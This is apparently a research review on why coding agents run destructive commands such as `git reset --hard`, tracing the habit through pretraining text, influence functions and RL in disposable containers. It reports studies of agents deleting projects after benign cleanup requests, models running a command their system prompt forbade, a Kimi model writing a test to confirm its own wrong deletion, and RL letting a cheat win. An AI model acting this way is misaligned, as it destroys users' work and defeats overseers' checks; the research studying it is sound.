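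*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a model's answer and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training data. The tool keeps only the longest and most unusual passages, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each, so it will probably leave out a short, common command. Matches also cannot continue past a line break, so a two-line recipe never matches as a whole. The tool is poor for counting, but it can help find the source of an unusual sentence in an agent's explanation. It also covers data from later training stages, which a search of web text would miss.

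Exact search has trouble with small changes in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variable names had been changed. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because every new name broke the match. For seven-token fragments, OLMoTrace did better. Commands are more like these fragments, since people change the branch name but not `git reset --hard`, so a search should leave out the branch name.

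### Counting recommendations

Even the fixed part of a command has several spellings. Three of the pages described earlier write the same `git clean` command as `-fdx`, `-fxd` and `-xdf`. Some search strings also match other commands. A search for `git push --force` counts every `git push --force-with-lease`, so the researcher has to search for the longer string separately and subtract its count.

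| Command | Other forms to search for | Accidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | `rm -fr`, `rm -r -f`, `rm -Rf` | `git rm -rf`, a Git command |
| `git reset --hard` | `git reset HEAD~ --hard`; `git reset –hard`, where blog software has merged the hyphens into a dash | Few |
| `git clean -fdx` | The five other orders of the letters; `git clean -f -d -x` | Few |
| `git push --force` | `git push -f`, `git push origin main --force`, `git push origin +main` | `git push --force-with-lease` |
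| `DROP DATABASE` | `drop database`, `dropdb` | `DROP DATABASE LINK`, which removes only a connection in Oracle's database system |

After listing the variants and removing accidental matches, the researcher draws a random sample of hits and reads each one in its document. Taking at most one hit per document prevents a long tutorial from dominating the sample. Two people should label the hits separately and compare results, because the right category is not always obvious.

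Suppose a search for all forms of `git reset --hard` returns 1,000,000 hits and the researcher samples 400 of them. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Label | Example | Hits in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Run `git reset --hard` to get a clean start" | 180 |
| Warning | "Never run `git reset --hard` with unsaved edits" | 40 |
| Script line | The command in a deployment script | 120 |
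| Incident report | "I ran `git reset --hard` and lost my afternoon" | 20 |
| Other | A manual page or an exam question | 40 |

Of the 400 hits, 180 (45%) are recommendations, which suggests about 450,000 recommendations in the whole corpus. The raw count would have overstated that number by more than half a million.

The researcher then checks whether each recommendation has a warning nearby, for instance within 500 characters on either side. The warning should name the loss the command can cause, so "be careful" would not qualify. If 72 of the 180 recommendations have such a warning, the share is 40%. With a sample of this size, the true figure probably lies between 33% and 47%.

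Duplicates can change the result. If 30 of the recommendations without a warning are copies of a single answer, republished by sites that collect other people's text, counting that answer once leaves 151 recommendations, of which 72 (48%) have a warning. This figure better reflects what people have advised. A measure of what the model was trained on should include any copies that were still in the data during training.

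Weighting can matter even more. If the developers repeated the pages with warnings three times on average and used the others once, the training data would contain 216 recommendations with a warning for every 108 without, and the share with a warning would rise to 67%. A search of raw Common Crawl dumps has a similar problem, because developers discard most of those pages before training. A count is most useful when the researcher knows which documents were used in training and how many times each one appeared.

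A count of destructive commands also shows little about how people usually respond to a problem. When `git pull` stops to protect local edits, Git prints `Your local changes to the following files would be overwritten by merge`. A researcher could search for that message instead and record whether the advice after it is to stash, commit or reset. If most answers recommended stashing, a large number of hard resets elsewhere in the corpus would be less worrying. This count better reflects an agent's situation, since the agent is often responding to the same error message.

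None of these figures measures influence. Liu and colleagues caution against interpreting the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's output. A model might learn more from one detailed explanation than from a hundred script lines. It might also learn the command from pages that recommend it and the danger from incident reports on other pages. Influence functions estimate more directly how much a training document affected an output, but Liu and colleagues consider that they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

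### Newer text that forbids the commands

Since coding agents became popular, developers have been writing a new kind of text about these commands, addressed to the agents. Some of it is in harness instructions and code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent with five layers of protection. The first is prompt instructions, including rules for working with Git. Another is a blocklist named `DANGEROUS_PATTERNS`, which the harness uses to check commands.

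A blocklist has to spell out the commands it blocks, so a public one might contain `rm -rf` with no explanation around it. An exact search would count it, and a hurried labeller might mistake it for a script line. Samples of recent text therefore need a sixth label for prohibitions.

Other safeguards leave less text to count. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness built for its experiments, with a permission layer that decides whether to allow an action, ask about it or deny it. The harness also blocks the agent from overwriting a file it has not read in the current session. This second rule protects files without naming any command, so a model trained on the code might not connect it with `git reset --hard`.

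Developers also add rules files, such as `AGENTS.md`, to their projects to tell agents how to work there. They might include a line forbidding `git push --force`. These files are usually in Markdown, so they can enter a corpus the same way as READMEs and are subject to the same filters and weights.

Agents contribute their own text, including scripts, commits and session transcripts. StarCoder2's developers removed pull requests opened by bots, and identified bots in GitHub discussions by keywords in their usernames. An agent working through its user's account would probably get past such a check. The developers also kept only the latest version of each project, so the dataset would not include a cleanup script that an agent wrote and someone later deleted. Transcripts may be more informative than commits or forum answers, because they can include the user's objection after an agent has reset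 a folder with unsaved work in it.

Published accounts of agents deleting people's work usually quote the command responsible, so they add to the raw count of mentions, as do blocklists and rules files. Mentions of `git reset --hard` could therefore increase while recommendations of it become less common. Detecting this would require a sample of mentions sorted by date and labelled by whether they recommend the command.

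The open corpora described here are too old for much of this comparison. The Stack v2 uses an archive from September 2023, and Dolma 3's code is a subset of it. Dolma 3's web pages stop at the end of 2024, and the newest dump that Xu and colleagues indexed is from March 2025, but OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as August 2026. To see how the text has changed, researchers would have to index newer Common Crawl dumps and label samples from them in the same way.

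## What a base model learns from the advice

The model gives every possible next token a probability, and pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 90% and about 4.6 when p is 1%. Averaged over the corpus, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context.

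The probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, if someone has asked how to force a pull, and the model begins the answer with `git` at a probability of 0.8, then `reset` at 0.5, then `--hard` at 0.9, the whole command has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. This is the conditional probability P(command | context), where the context is everything that precedes the command. For an agent, the context includes the harness's instructions, the user's request and the output of every command so far, so the probability of running `git reset --hard` varies with all of these.

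### Checks that nobody wrote down

Imagine 100 developers whose `git pull` has stopped to protect local edits. Eighty of them don't need the edits, and 70 of those run `git reset --hard`. The other 20 do need them, and only 2 of those run it. Each developer then posts the error message and the command that solved the problem, without mentioning whether the edits mattered. A model with nothing but these posts to learn from would arrive at

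P(reset | error message) = 0.80 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.72.

These developers were careful, since nine in ten of those with something to lose avoided the reset. But they decided by glancing at the folder or remembering what was in it, and their posts don't record that check. When the model later works in the folder of someone who needs the edits, these developers would run the reset 10% of the time, but the model has learned to run it 72% of the time.

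The post by christopher-paul-shaw, a title followed by one line of commands, is an extreme case. It teaches the model to associate a problem with a command, but not when to avoid the command. Longer tutorials may include an instruction to run `git status` first, which teaches the model that a check often comes before the command. But they seldom show different outputs of `git status` leading to different decisions. A terminal log in which `git status` lists an edited file and the developer then stashes it would directly teach the model that the decision depends on the output.

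A real base model is trained on manual pages, warnings and accounts of lost work as well as the posts, and it may combine them to infer that a hard reset is a bad idea when `report.py` has unsaved edits. Experiments are needed to measure how well it does this, because the frequencies in the text don't determine it.

### When the probability should rise or fall

A compiler error, a folder named `build` and a `.gitignore` file that lists it should all make a base model more likely to predict `rm -rf build`. The model probably learns this well from the corpus, since advice about broken builds includes the folder's name, which usually shows that its contents are replaceable.

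A base model may learn to treat uncommitted edits as making a hard reset more likely, when they should make it less likely. Advice on forcing a pull often responds to Git's message about local edits with `git reset --hard`, so in such text the command often follows a mention of local edits. An agent that sees the same message is in the situation where the advice most often recommends the command and where running it does the most harm.

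When a terminal prompt indicates a production server, such as `root@prod-db-1`, the model should assign `DROP DATABASE` a probability close to zero. But people rarely publish production sessions in which nothing went wrong, and some of the sessions they do publish are accounts of disasters in which the command does come next. Those accounts teach the model that the command follows that prompt, though they can also teach it that the command was a mistake. Next-token prediction reinforces both lessons because it trains the model to continue the text as its author did, whether or not the author was giving good advice.

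### Deprecated functions

The closest measurements of this kind concern program code, so they apply to destructive commands by analogy. A library's developers sometimes deprecate a function, which means they advise against using it and plan to remove it. PyTorch, for example, replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Old code that calls the deprecated function stays online, as do old answers containing `git push --force`.

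Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 9,022 functions in public repositories that used a deprecated version and 19,103 that used the newer one. They cut each function off just before the relevant line and asked seven models to continue it. Five of the seven were base models, which makes this older study more relevant here than many recent ones.

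In at least three-quarters of cases, the models used neither version. When they used one of the two, their choice depended largely on the surrounding code. They chose the deprecated version 70–90% of the time in functions that had originally used it, and 9–18% of the time in functions that had originally used the newer one. For the six models with public weights, Wang and colleagues also computed the probability of each name, and found that the deprecated name was more probable in functions that had used the deprecated version and the newer name was more probable in the others. In CodeGen, the overall share of deprecated choices rose with model size, from 25% in the smallest of three versions to 34% in the largest.

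The models did worst where the context gave few clues. PyTorch had moved many functions without changing how people use them, so the code around the old and new names looked similar, and the models chose the deprecated name roughly 50–70% of the time. For NumPy, where the surrounding code differed more, they chose it less than 20% of the time. Seaborn was an exception to this pattern. The result is still worrying for Git commands, because a question about forcing a pull can read the same whether or not the local edits matter.

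Wang and colleagues could not inspect every model's training data, so they used the number of old and new functions in public repositories as a stand-in. The test functions also came from such repositories, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Part of the effect could therefore be recall of particular functions rather than a general sense of what old code looks like. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) reports a related problem in earlier experiments on removing deprecated functions from a model's knowledge, which did not always check first that the model would produce the deprecated call in the given context. Researchers trying to remove a Git habit would need to make the same check.

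### Insecure code

Security researchers have studied a similar pattern for longer. In an early test of GitHub Copilot, which *GenSIaC* (2025) summarises, Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 programming scenarios in which the tool could introduce a known weakness. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable, but this isn't a rate for everyday use because the scenarios were chosen for their risk. In a later trial with 58 computer science students, those using an AI assistant introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those working without one. A model that learned from human code may introduce such bugs about as often as the people who wrote it.

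Modern models still have this problem. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites recent studies in which their code had more security problems than code written by people. In C, the models often left out defensive checks, such as making sure that data fits the space reserved for it. This resembles skipping `git status`, because the program still runs and the omission matters only when the input is unusual.

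Some of the insecure patterns are themselves common coding idioms. When asked for a Python function that performs AES encryption, models produced code with a hard-coded key and ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks identically and so reveals patterns in the data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) attributes this to insecure code in public repositories. This is plausible, but a match between a model's output and common public code doesn't prove that the public code caused the output.

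*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code quality, found ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to vulnerable output. In one, researchers trained a model on data that included malicious hardware-design code with a trigger, and the model produced the malicious code when the trigger appeared. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between training examples and output, because the researchers controlled the training data. However, they planted the examples deliberately, whereas advice about `git reset --hard` competes with a great deal of other text about Git. Another study in the review provides weaker evidence, because it measured only poorly structured output and suggested public code as the explanation.

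### A vague request to clean up

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to destructive commands. The researchers studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They started with ordinary tasks and had a language model reword each request, watch what the agent did, and try again, up to ten times, if the agent hadn't caused harm. Other models checked that each request still sounded realistic and didn't ask for the harm.

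One request was to "clean up any untracked files and build artifacts" to get the project ready for production, then upload the result to the server. The repository had no commits yet, so every file in it was untracked. The agent noticed this but still ran `git clean`, which deleted the project, and pushed an empty commit. In their analysis of such requests, Jones and colleagues say the wording leads to `git clean -fd` and `git clean -fdX`.

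Requests for a clean or tidy result were the largest group among those that caused harm, accounting for 100 of 437 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31 of 87 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. These counts include only requests selected because they caused harm, so they don't show how often an agent deletes files when someone asks it to tidy up. The team also repeated 152 of the Haiku requests five times each. Harm of some kind recurred at least once for 87.5% of these requests and in 57.6% of the individual runs. The same words in the same starting environment led to harm in some runs and not in others, as one would expect if the context sets the probability of harm.

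The study shows a link from a request to a command, but not where the link came from. Both Claude models had completed post-training, and nobody outside Anthropic can say what their base models would have done. The wording is also a confound, because "untracked files" is Git's term and Git's manual describes `git clean` as the command that removes them. A model could have learned the connection from the documentation alone.

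Jones and colleagues then gave 117 of the harmful requests to seven other agents. Each agent caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 35–54% of these requests. Shared public text, similar training tasks, or training one model on another's transcripts could explain why agents from different developers fail on the same requests.

Agents can also delete the wrong thing because they misjudge what a project needs. *RepoClean* (2026) tested seven models on removing obsolete code from software projects. All seven broke tests that had passed before, in a total of 115 runs. In one case, a Kimi model deleted an interface the project still needed and wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone, which passed. A forum answer linking "clean up" to a command probably didn't cause that mistake, and misjudgement may also have contributed to the `git clean` case.

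### Tracing an output back to documents

To find out whether a particular page made a model more likely to suggest `git reset --hard`, one could remove the page, train the model again and compare. Doing this for every page would be hopelessly expensive. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. For a training document z and an output q, the basic formula is

influence(z, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

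L is the penalty described above, summed over a text. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how small changes to each of the model's weights would change the penalty on the document, and ∇L(q) does the same for the output. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also made the output more likely, and the score is positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average penalty over the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Its inverse reduces the contribution of weight changes that would sharply raise the penalty on the rest of the corpus. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability of the output by about 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Without that document, a command with a probability of 2% would have had a probability of less than 1%.

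In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For the mathematical questions, Stack Exchange material appeared among the most influential documents about ten times as often as its share of the corpus predicts, and other code about twice as often. The same sources were also over-represented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so forum text seems to have had an outsized effect in both directions.

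The 500 most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger), but almost never the answer to a mathematical one. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to demonstrate a method, such as code for calculating a slope, and the same documents helped with many questions of the same type. Recalling `git reset --hard` may be more like recalling a fact, while deciding whether a folder is safe to reset may be more like applying a method. If so, a model could learn the command from pages that contain it and learn caution from pages that demonstrate careful work with other tools. This is speculation, because Ruis and colleagues tested no shell commands. They also examined only a sample of the corpus and ignored the models' fine-tuning data.

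Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influence functions find the right documents. They trained small models on a full corpus and again with certain sentences removed, such as those that teach the difference between "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself". After checking that the second model had not learned the distinction, they tested whether influence functions picked out the missing sentences. The documents with high scores were relevant on average, but many did not contain the grammar or fact in question. The largest training run used 5.6 billion tokens, whereas developers train the leading models on trillions.

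Their technique of comparing two outputs would suit Git well. A researcher could compute each document's influence on the model responding to an error message with `git reset --hard`, then subtract its influence on the model responding to the same message with `git stash`. The influence of pages that only make the model more likely to mention Git would largely cancel out, leaving the pages that favour one command over the other.

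But command idioms are a hard case for the method. If a thousand pages recommend a hard reset, removing one changes almost nothing, because the other 999 still recommend it. Each page could receive a tiny score even if together they account for the whole habit. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that removing documents one at a time tends to miss such group effects, and that the result also varies with the randomness of retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise finds that redundant documents make attribution worse. It also notes that ordinary keyword search has beaten gradient-based methods in some comparisons and lost to them in others.

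Even a confident score may poorly predict the effect of changing the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. The computation required is a further obstacle. *LoRIF* (2026) reports the first reusable attribution of this kind for a model with 70 billion weights, covering 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. A pretraining corpus contains billions of documents, and gradient-based methods remain impractical at the scale of the leading models.

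### Knowing the danger and running the command

A model can describe a command's danger accurately and still run it. Pretraining can make a model more likely both to write "this discards uncommitted changes" when someone asks about `git reset --hard` and to write the command itself in the middle of a working session. A tutorial that warns about a hard reset and then gives the command teaches a model to warn and then proceed.

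*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in trained agents. In one scenario, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) absolutely forbade `git reset --hard`, but the user asked the agent to run `git reset --hard HEAD~3` to undo three commits. Six of the eight models never ran it. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, checked `git status`, explained that it could not run the command and offered three safer ways to undo the commits. Doubao-Seed-1.8 obeyed the prohibition only 25% of the time, and ChatGLM-4.6 never obeyed it.

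In the run that Ding and colleagues describe, ChatGLM-4.6 checked the state of the repository and suggested backups, then ran the forbidden command. Its precautions show some awareness of the risk. A general preference for users over system prompts doesn't fully explain the result, since the same model always obeyed a system prompt that banned emoji, even when the user asked for them. However, each of these percentages comes from only a few runs. The user had also typed out the exact command, so the test measures which instruction a model follows and provides little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

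Doubao-Seed-1.8 ran `git stash` and `git status` before the reset. The stash would have saved any edits to tracked files, and the three commits would still have been in the reflog, so the agent broke its instructions but did little damage. It then recommended `git clean -fd`, which would delete any untracked files the stash had missed. Stash, hard reset and clean, in that order, are the main steps of freeCodeCamp's safer recipe for forcing a pull. The model may have learned the sequence from such pages, but a single transcript can't show that it did.

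## What reinforcement learning in disposable containers adds

RL starts from the probability the base model gives `git reset --hard` after a particular error message. Rollout scores then raise or lower that probability, and the forum answers and their warnings no longer affect it directly.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to repair a small web application whose tests fail. The training system starts a fresh container with the repository at a fixed commit, the libraries the project needs and a description of the fault. In an August 2026 report on a security incident, OpenAI describes infrastructure of this kind. Training and evaluation runs had their own isolated containers, with tools such as a shell, Python and a way to install packages. One step then goes roughly as follows:

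1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight, each time in a new container. It issues a command, reads the output and continues until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit.
2. The training system runs the project's tests on the files each attempt has left behind. An attempt that passes scores 1, and one that fails scores 0.
3. The system subtracts the average score of the eight attempts from each individual score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
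4. It changes the model's weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. It discards the containers.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, works much like this, although the full version also rescales the scores.

Say four of the eight attempts run `git clean -fdx` and reinstall everything, and three of those pass. The other four read the error message and trace the fault, and two of those pass. The average score is 5/8, or 0.625, so each pass has an advantage of 0.375 and each failure −0.625. The advantages add up to +0.5 for the four attempts that delete files and −0.5 for the other four. This step therefore makes deletion more likely because of one extra pass, which may have been luck.

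The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if an agent ran `git clean -fdx` needlessly and then fixed the real fault in `login.py`, training encourages both actions. Over many tasks, training should make the useless command only slightly more likely, as long as it is equally common in passing and failing attempts. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and nothing changes, even if some of the attempts were reckless.

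The agent does lose its reward for some deletions. The tests fail if it removes `node_modules` in a container that cannot download the libraries again, or if it deletes a handwritten settings file that the tests read. An agent can therefore learn in a container to protect whatever the tests depend on. But no test reads `notes.md`, so deleting it would not lower the reward even if somebody had put a copy in the container.

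Uncommitted changes also mean something different in a container. If the repository starts out clean, the agent made every change that `git status` lists, and `git reset --hard` is often a sensible way to undo its own failed attempt. On a developer's laptop, the same output may list her half-finished `report.py`. Training would give an agent no reason to treat the two cases differently unless someone simulates a user's edits, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. This is one possible explanation for why earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits.

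### An update for two strategies

A simplified calculation shows how much the outcome can depend on the base model. Suppose the agent has only two ways to repair a broken build. It deletes and rebuilds in a share p of rollouts and diagnoses the fault in the rest. The average rewards of these strategies are R₁ and R₂, respectively.

In the simplified update, each training step multiplies the share of a strategy by e raised to the power η × (its average reward), then rescales the two shares so that they add up to 1. The learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of the steps. Rescaling affects both shares equally, so each step multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by e to the power η × (R₁ − R₂). Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

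log-odds after t steps = initial log-odds + η × t × (R₁ − R₂).

Suppose η is 1, and deleting and rebuilding passes the tests 60% of the time while diagnosing passes 50%, a difference of 0.1. Fifty steps then add 5 to the log-odds of deleting. If the agent starts by deleting in 30% of rollouts, its log-odds rise from −0.85 to 4.15, and it ends up deleting in about 98%. If it starts at 0.1%, its log-odds rise from −6.91 to −1.91, and it ends up at about 13%. The two agents have the same tasks and rewards, and differ only in how often they deleted before reinforcement learning.

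If the strategies earn the same reward, both agents keep their initial deletion rates. If deletion earns 0.1 less than diagnosis, the first agent's rate falls from 30% to about 0.3%, so RL can also remove an inherited habit. RL cannot reinforce a strategy that the agent never samples. A language model rarely gives any command a probability of exactly zero, but a command can be too unlikely to appear in the available rollouts.

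### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a rare strategy as if the agent tried it at every step. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses an update closer to the usual methods. The update to a strategy is proportional both to how far its reward exceeds the average and to how often the agent samples it. For two strategies, the log-odds then change at each step by 2p(1−p) × η × (R₁ − R₂). The extra factor, 2p(1−p), is at most one half and is close to zero for a rare strategy.

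| Starting share of "delete and rebuild" | Difference in average reward | Share after 50 steps, simplified formula | Share after 50 steps, scaled by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.1 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.1% | +0.1 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | −0.1 | 0.3% | 10% |

With the scaled update, the agent that starts at 0.1% would need about 5,000 steps to delete in half its rollouts, compared with about 70 under the simplified formula. The starting share therefore matters even more than the first calculation suggested. A strategy with a 0.1% share would also appear in fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight attempts, so most steps would provide no information about it.

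The prediction that equally rewarded strategies keep their relative frequencies also fails when a third strategy does worse. Suppose an agent deletes and rebuilds in 30% of rollouts, diagnoses the fault in 10%, and makes changes that never work in the other 60%. The first two strategies always pass the tests, so both beat the average by the same amount. But the agent samples deletion three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as strongly. With a learning rate of 1, a single step raises the ratio of deletion to diagnosis from 3 to about 3.4. Geodesic proves that this ratio keeps growing in a continuous version of the model, so deletion can crowd out diagnosis even though it is no better at passing tests.

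Chance could also lead two coding agents trained from the same base model to acquire different habits. Geodesic simulated 20 runs, each starting with two equally good and equally common strategies. With small batches and large steps, the runs ended with very different mixes of the two, depending on which strategy the first few samples happened to include.

In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest way of doing a task succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always succeeds. If the cheat is rare at the start, training first makes the honest method dominant, but with enough further steps the cheat takes over. Similarly, if deletion passes more tests, a careful base model might only delay a destructive habit, and how long the delay lasts would depend on how much RL the developer does.

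Giving each strategy a single share is another simplification, because a real agent's probability of running a command varies with its context. The same weights are used in every context, so a change made while the agent repairs a build in a container can carry over to somebody's laptop. Geodesic models this with two hidden tendencies that lead to the same actions in training and different actions elsewhere. For Git, one tendency might be to reset the folder whenever a build is broken, and the other to do so only when the modified files are the agent's own. In a container that starts clean, all the modified files are the agent's own, so both tendencies lead to `git reset --hard` and earn the same reward. Which one training strengthens then depends on which was more common beforehand. Pretraining text may have its largest lasting effect on choices like this one, where the tests reward both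 options equally.

### Habits that accompany success

A needless deletion can also become more common because it tends to occur in the same rollouts as something useful. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the output, it reads

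change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is 1 if a rollout contains the needless deletion and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that rollout. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to be high together. If 10% of rollouts contain `git clean -fdx` and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2 on average, the covariance is 0.02, and the share rises to 12%. The share can rise even if the command didn't cause the success. The equation can describe this change afterward but can't predict it, because nobody can know ω until the step has changed the weights.

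Soubki and colleagues first tested it on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave some actions a trait that did not affect the reward but was either more common or less common among good actions than among bad ones. The trait spread when it was associated with good actions and declined when it was associated with bad ones, but it could not change if no action had it.

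They then trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint saying that another person had suggested a certain answer, but the model was rewarded only for answering correctly. If the training hints were right at least half the time, the model later followed almost every wrong hint in testing. This case is less pure than the artificial one because following the hints was a useful shortcut. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right half the time beats guessing. Deleting a build folder that was causing a failure would be the same kind of shortcut. A reset that didn't help the tests pass would be more like the artificial trait.

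A useless reset could come to accompany success through imitation. If the transcripts used for supervised fine-tuning came from a strong older agent that always started with `git clean -fdx`, the new model might start the same way whenever it imitates that agent's competent work. Those rollouts would pass more often, so training would also make the command more frequent. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, attempts that include the command would have to pass more often than other attempts at that task. It would not be enough for the command to be common on easy tasks.

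### Which inherited habit grows

Researchers need to know what was in the pretraining text to see what RL does to habits learned from it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text that they chose themselves. The mixtures included up to three collections of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are programs in two recognizably different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose. The team then used RL to reward correct answers to school-level word problems and recorded which style the models used.

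The models soon settled on one style, usually within the first pass through the training problems, and almost entirely abandoned the others. The style they settled on was not always the one they had used most before RL. In one run, a small model began by writing 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but after RL it wrote almost exclusively in the TinyGSM style.

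The team then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the mixture. The new base model used the styles in about the same proportions as before, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. This time, the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's style during RL, and accuracy fell. The two-strategy formula cannot produce this result, since it always favours the strategy with the higher average reward. Chance early in RL, as in Geodesic's simulations, may have contributed. The result also suggests that a change in the corpus can alter the outcome of RL without clearly changing how often the base model uses each style. For Git, a base model that rarely suggests a hard reset could still have been trained on a corpus that makes the habit easy to reinforce.

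In most of the experiments, the model ended up using the style that was most accurate at the start of RL. The best style also depended on model size. On a mixture where the small model ended up writing programs in TinyGSM's style, the larger one shifted towards prose.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on TinyGSM alone, so RL could not shift it toward another dataset's style. Its answers still became more uniform. For example, the model had been mixing two kinds of quotation mark around the comment at the top of each program, and RL made it use one consistently, although this change is very unlikely to have made the arithmetic more accurate. RL might fix a cleanup command in the same way even if the command makes no difference to the tests, but a command, unlike a quotation mark, affects the rest of the rollout.

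A penalty ten times as large for moving away from the original model preserved some of the other styles, with about the same final accuracy. A model trained with such a penalty would therefore keep more of the base model's habits, including its cautious ones.

Even a poor reward can amplify what a model learned in pretraining. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) cites earlier research in which this happened with spurious rewards, which do not reflect whether the answer is right. Under the two-strategy formula, however, neither strategy should become more common if the reward is unrelated to the agent's choice. If the finding carries over to coding agents, more frequent deletion after RL would not prove that deletion had helped to pass the tests.

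Their own experiment shows RL making a finer distinction. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic that uses symbols in place of numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The model could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end. One version learned only to work forwards, another learned only to work backwards, and a third was trained on examples that used both methods at random.

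After supervised fine-tuning, all three versions solved about 80% of short problems. The team then trained them with RL on longer problems, rewarding correct final answers. On these, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The version with both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge. The methods came from fine-tuning examples, so the experiment shows RL amplifying behaviour from an earlier stage of training, rather than from pretraining in particular.

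An agent might learn to choose between `git stash` and `git reset --hard` in the same way, but only if the wrong choice lowers its score and the context contains some sign of which command is right. In a container with nobody else's edits, the agent never faces a case where the reset is wrong.

The team also varied the mixture of problems. When 90% of the RL problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the model's solutions ended up using it, but the model still matched the method to the problem. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent mostly on broken builds should expect more deletions in its rollouts, even if the agent deletes only build folders. A rise in total deletions is a sign of a reinforced destructive habit only if the agent also deletes more often in the same situation.

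### Behaviour the base model hardly shows

If RL only amplified existing habits, every destructive habit in a trained agent would come from an earlier stage of training. Researchers disagree about how much RL adds beyond amplification, and *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises the evidence on both sides. In favour of amplification, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL solve far more problems on the first try than their base models, but that the advantage often disappears when both get many tries. The base models could already produce the solutions but rarely did.

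By contrast, Yuan and colleagues taught models two operations, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). With RL, the models learned the combination and could use it in new settings. Shell commands are well suited to being combined this way. An agent that has learned from its corpus how to copy a folder, delete it and clone a repository may learn through RL to do all three in a row because this passes tests, even if no page in the corpus recommends the sequence.

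Qu tested when this works, using three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. One operation rotated a string of five digits, and the other added three to its first digit. Problems required two to four operations in sequence, and the models were rewarded only if every step was correct. The models that had learned both operations separately could perform each one almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, none produced a complete solution. RL then did not improve two of the three models.

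This changed when Qwen3-1.7B was first trained on a few worked examples of combined operations. After 100 examples, RL raised the share of problems it solved on an average attempt from 6% to 45%. After 300, RL raised it from 75% to 99%. Similarly, a modest number of transcripts in supervised fine-tuning might be enough to introduce a destructive sequence that RL then makes routine. Such a habit would originate in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining or RL.

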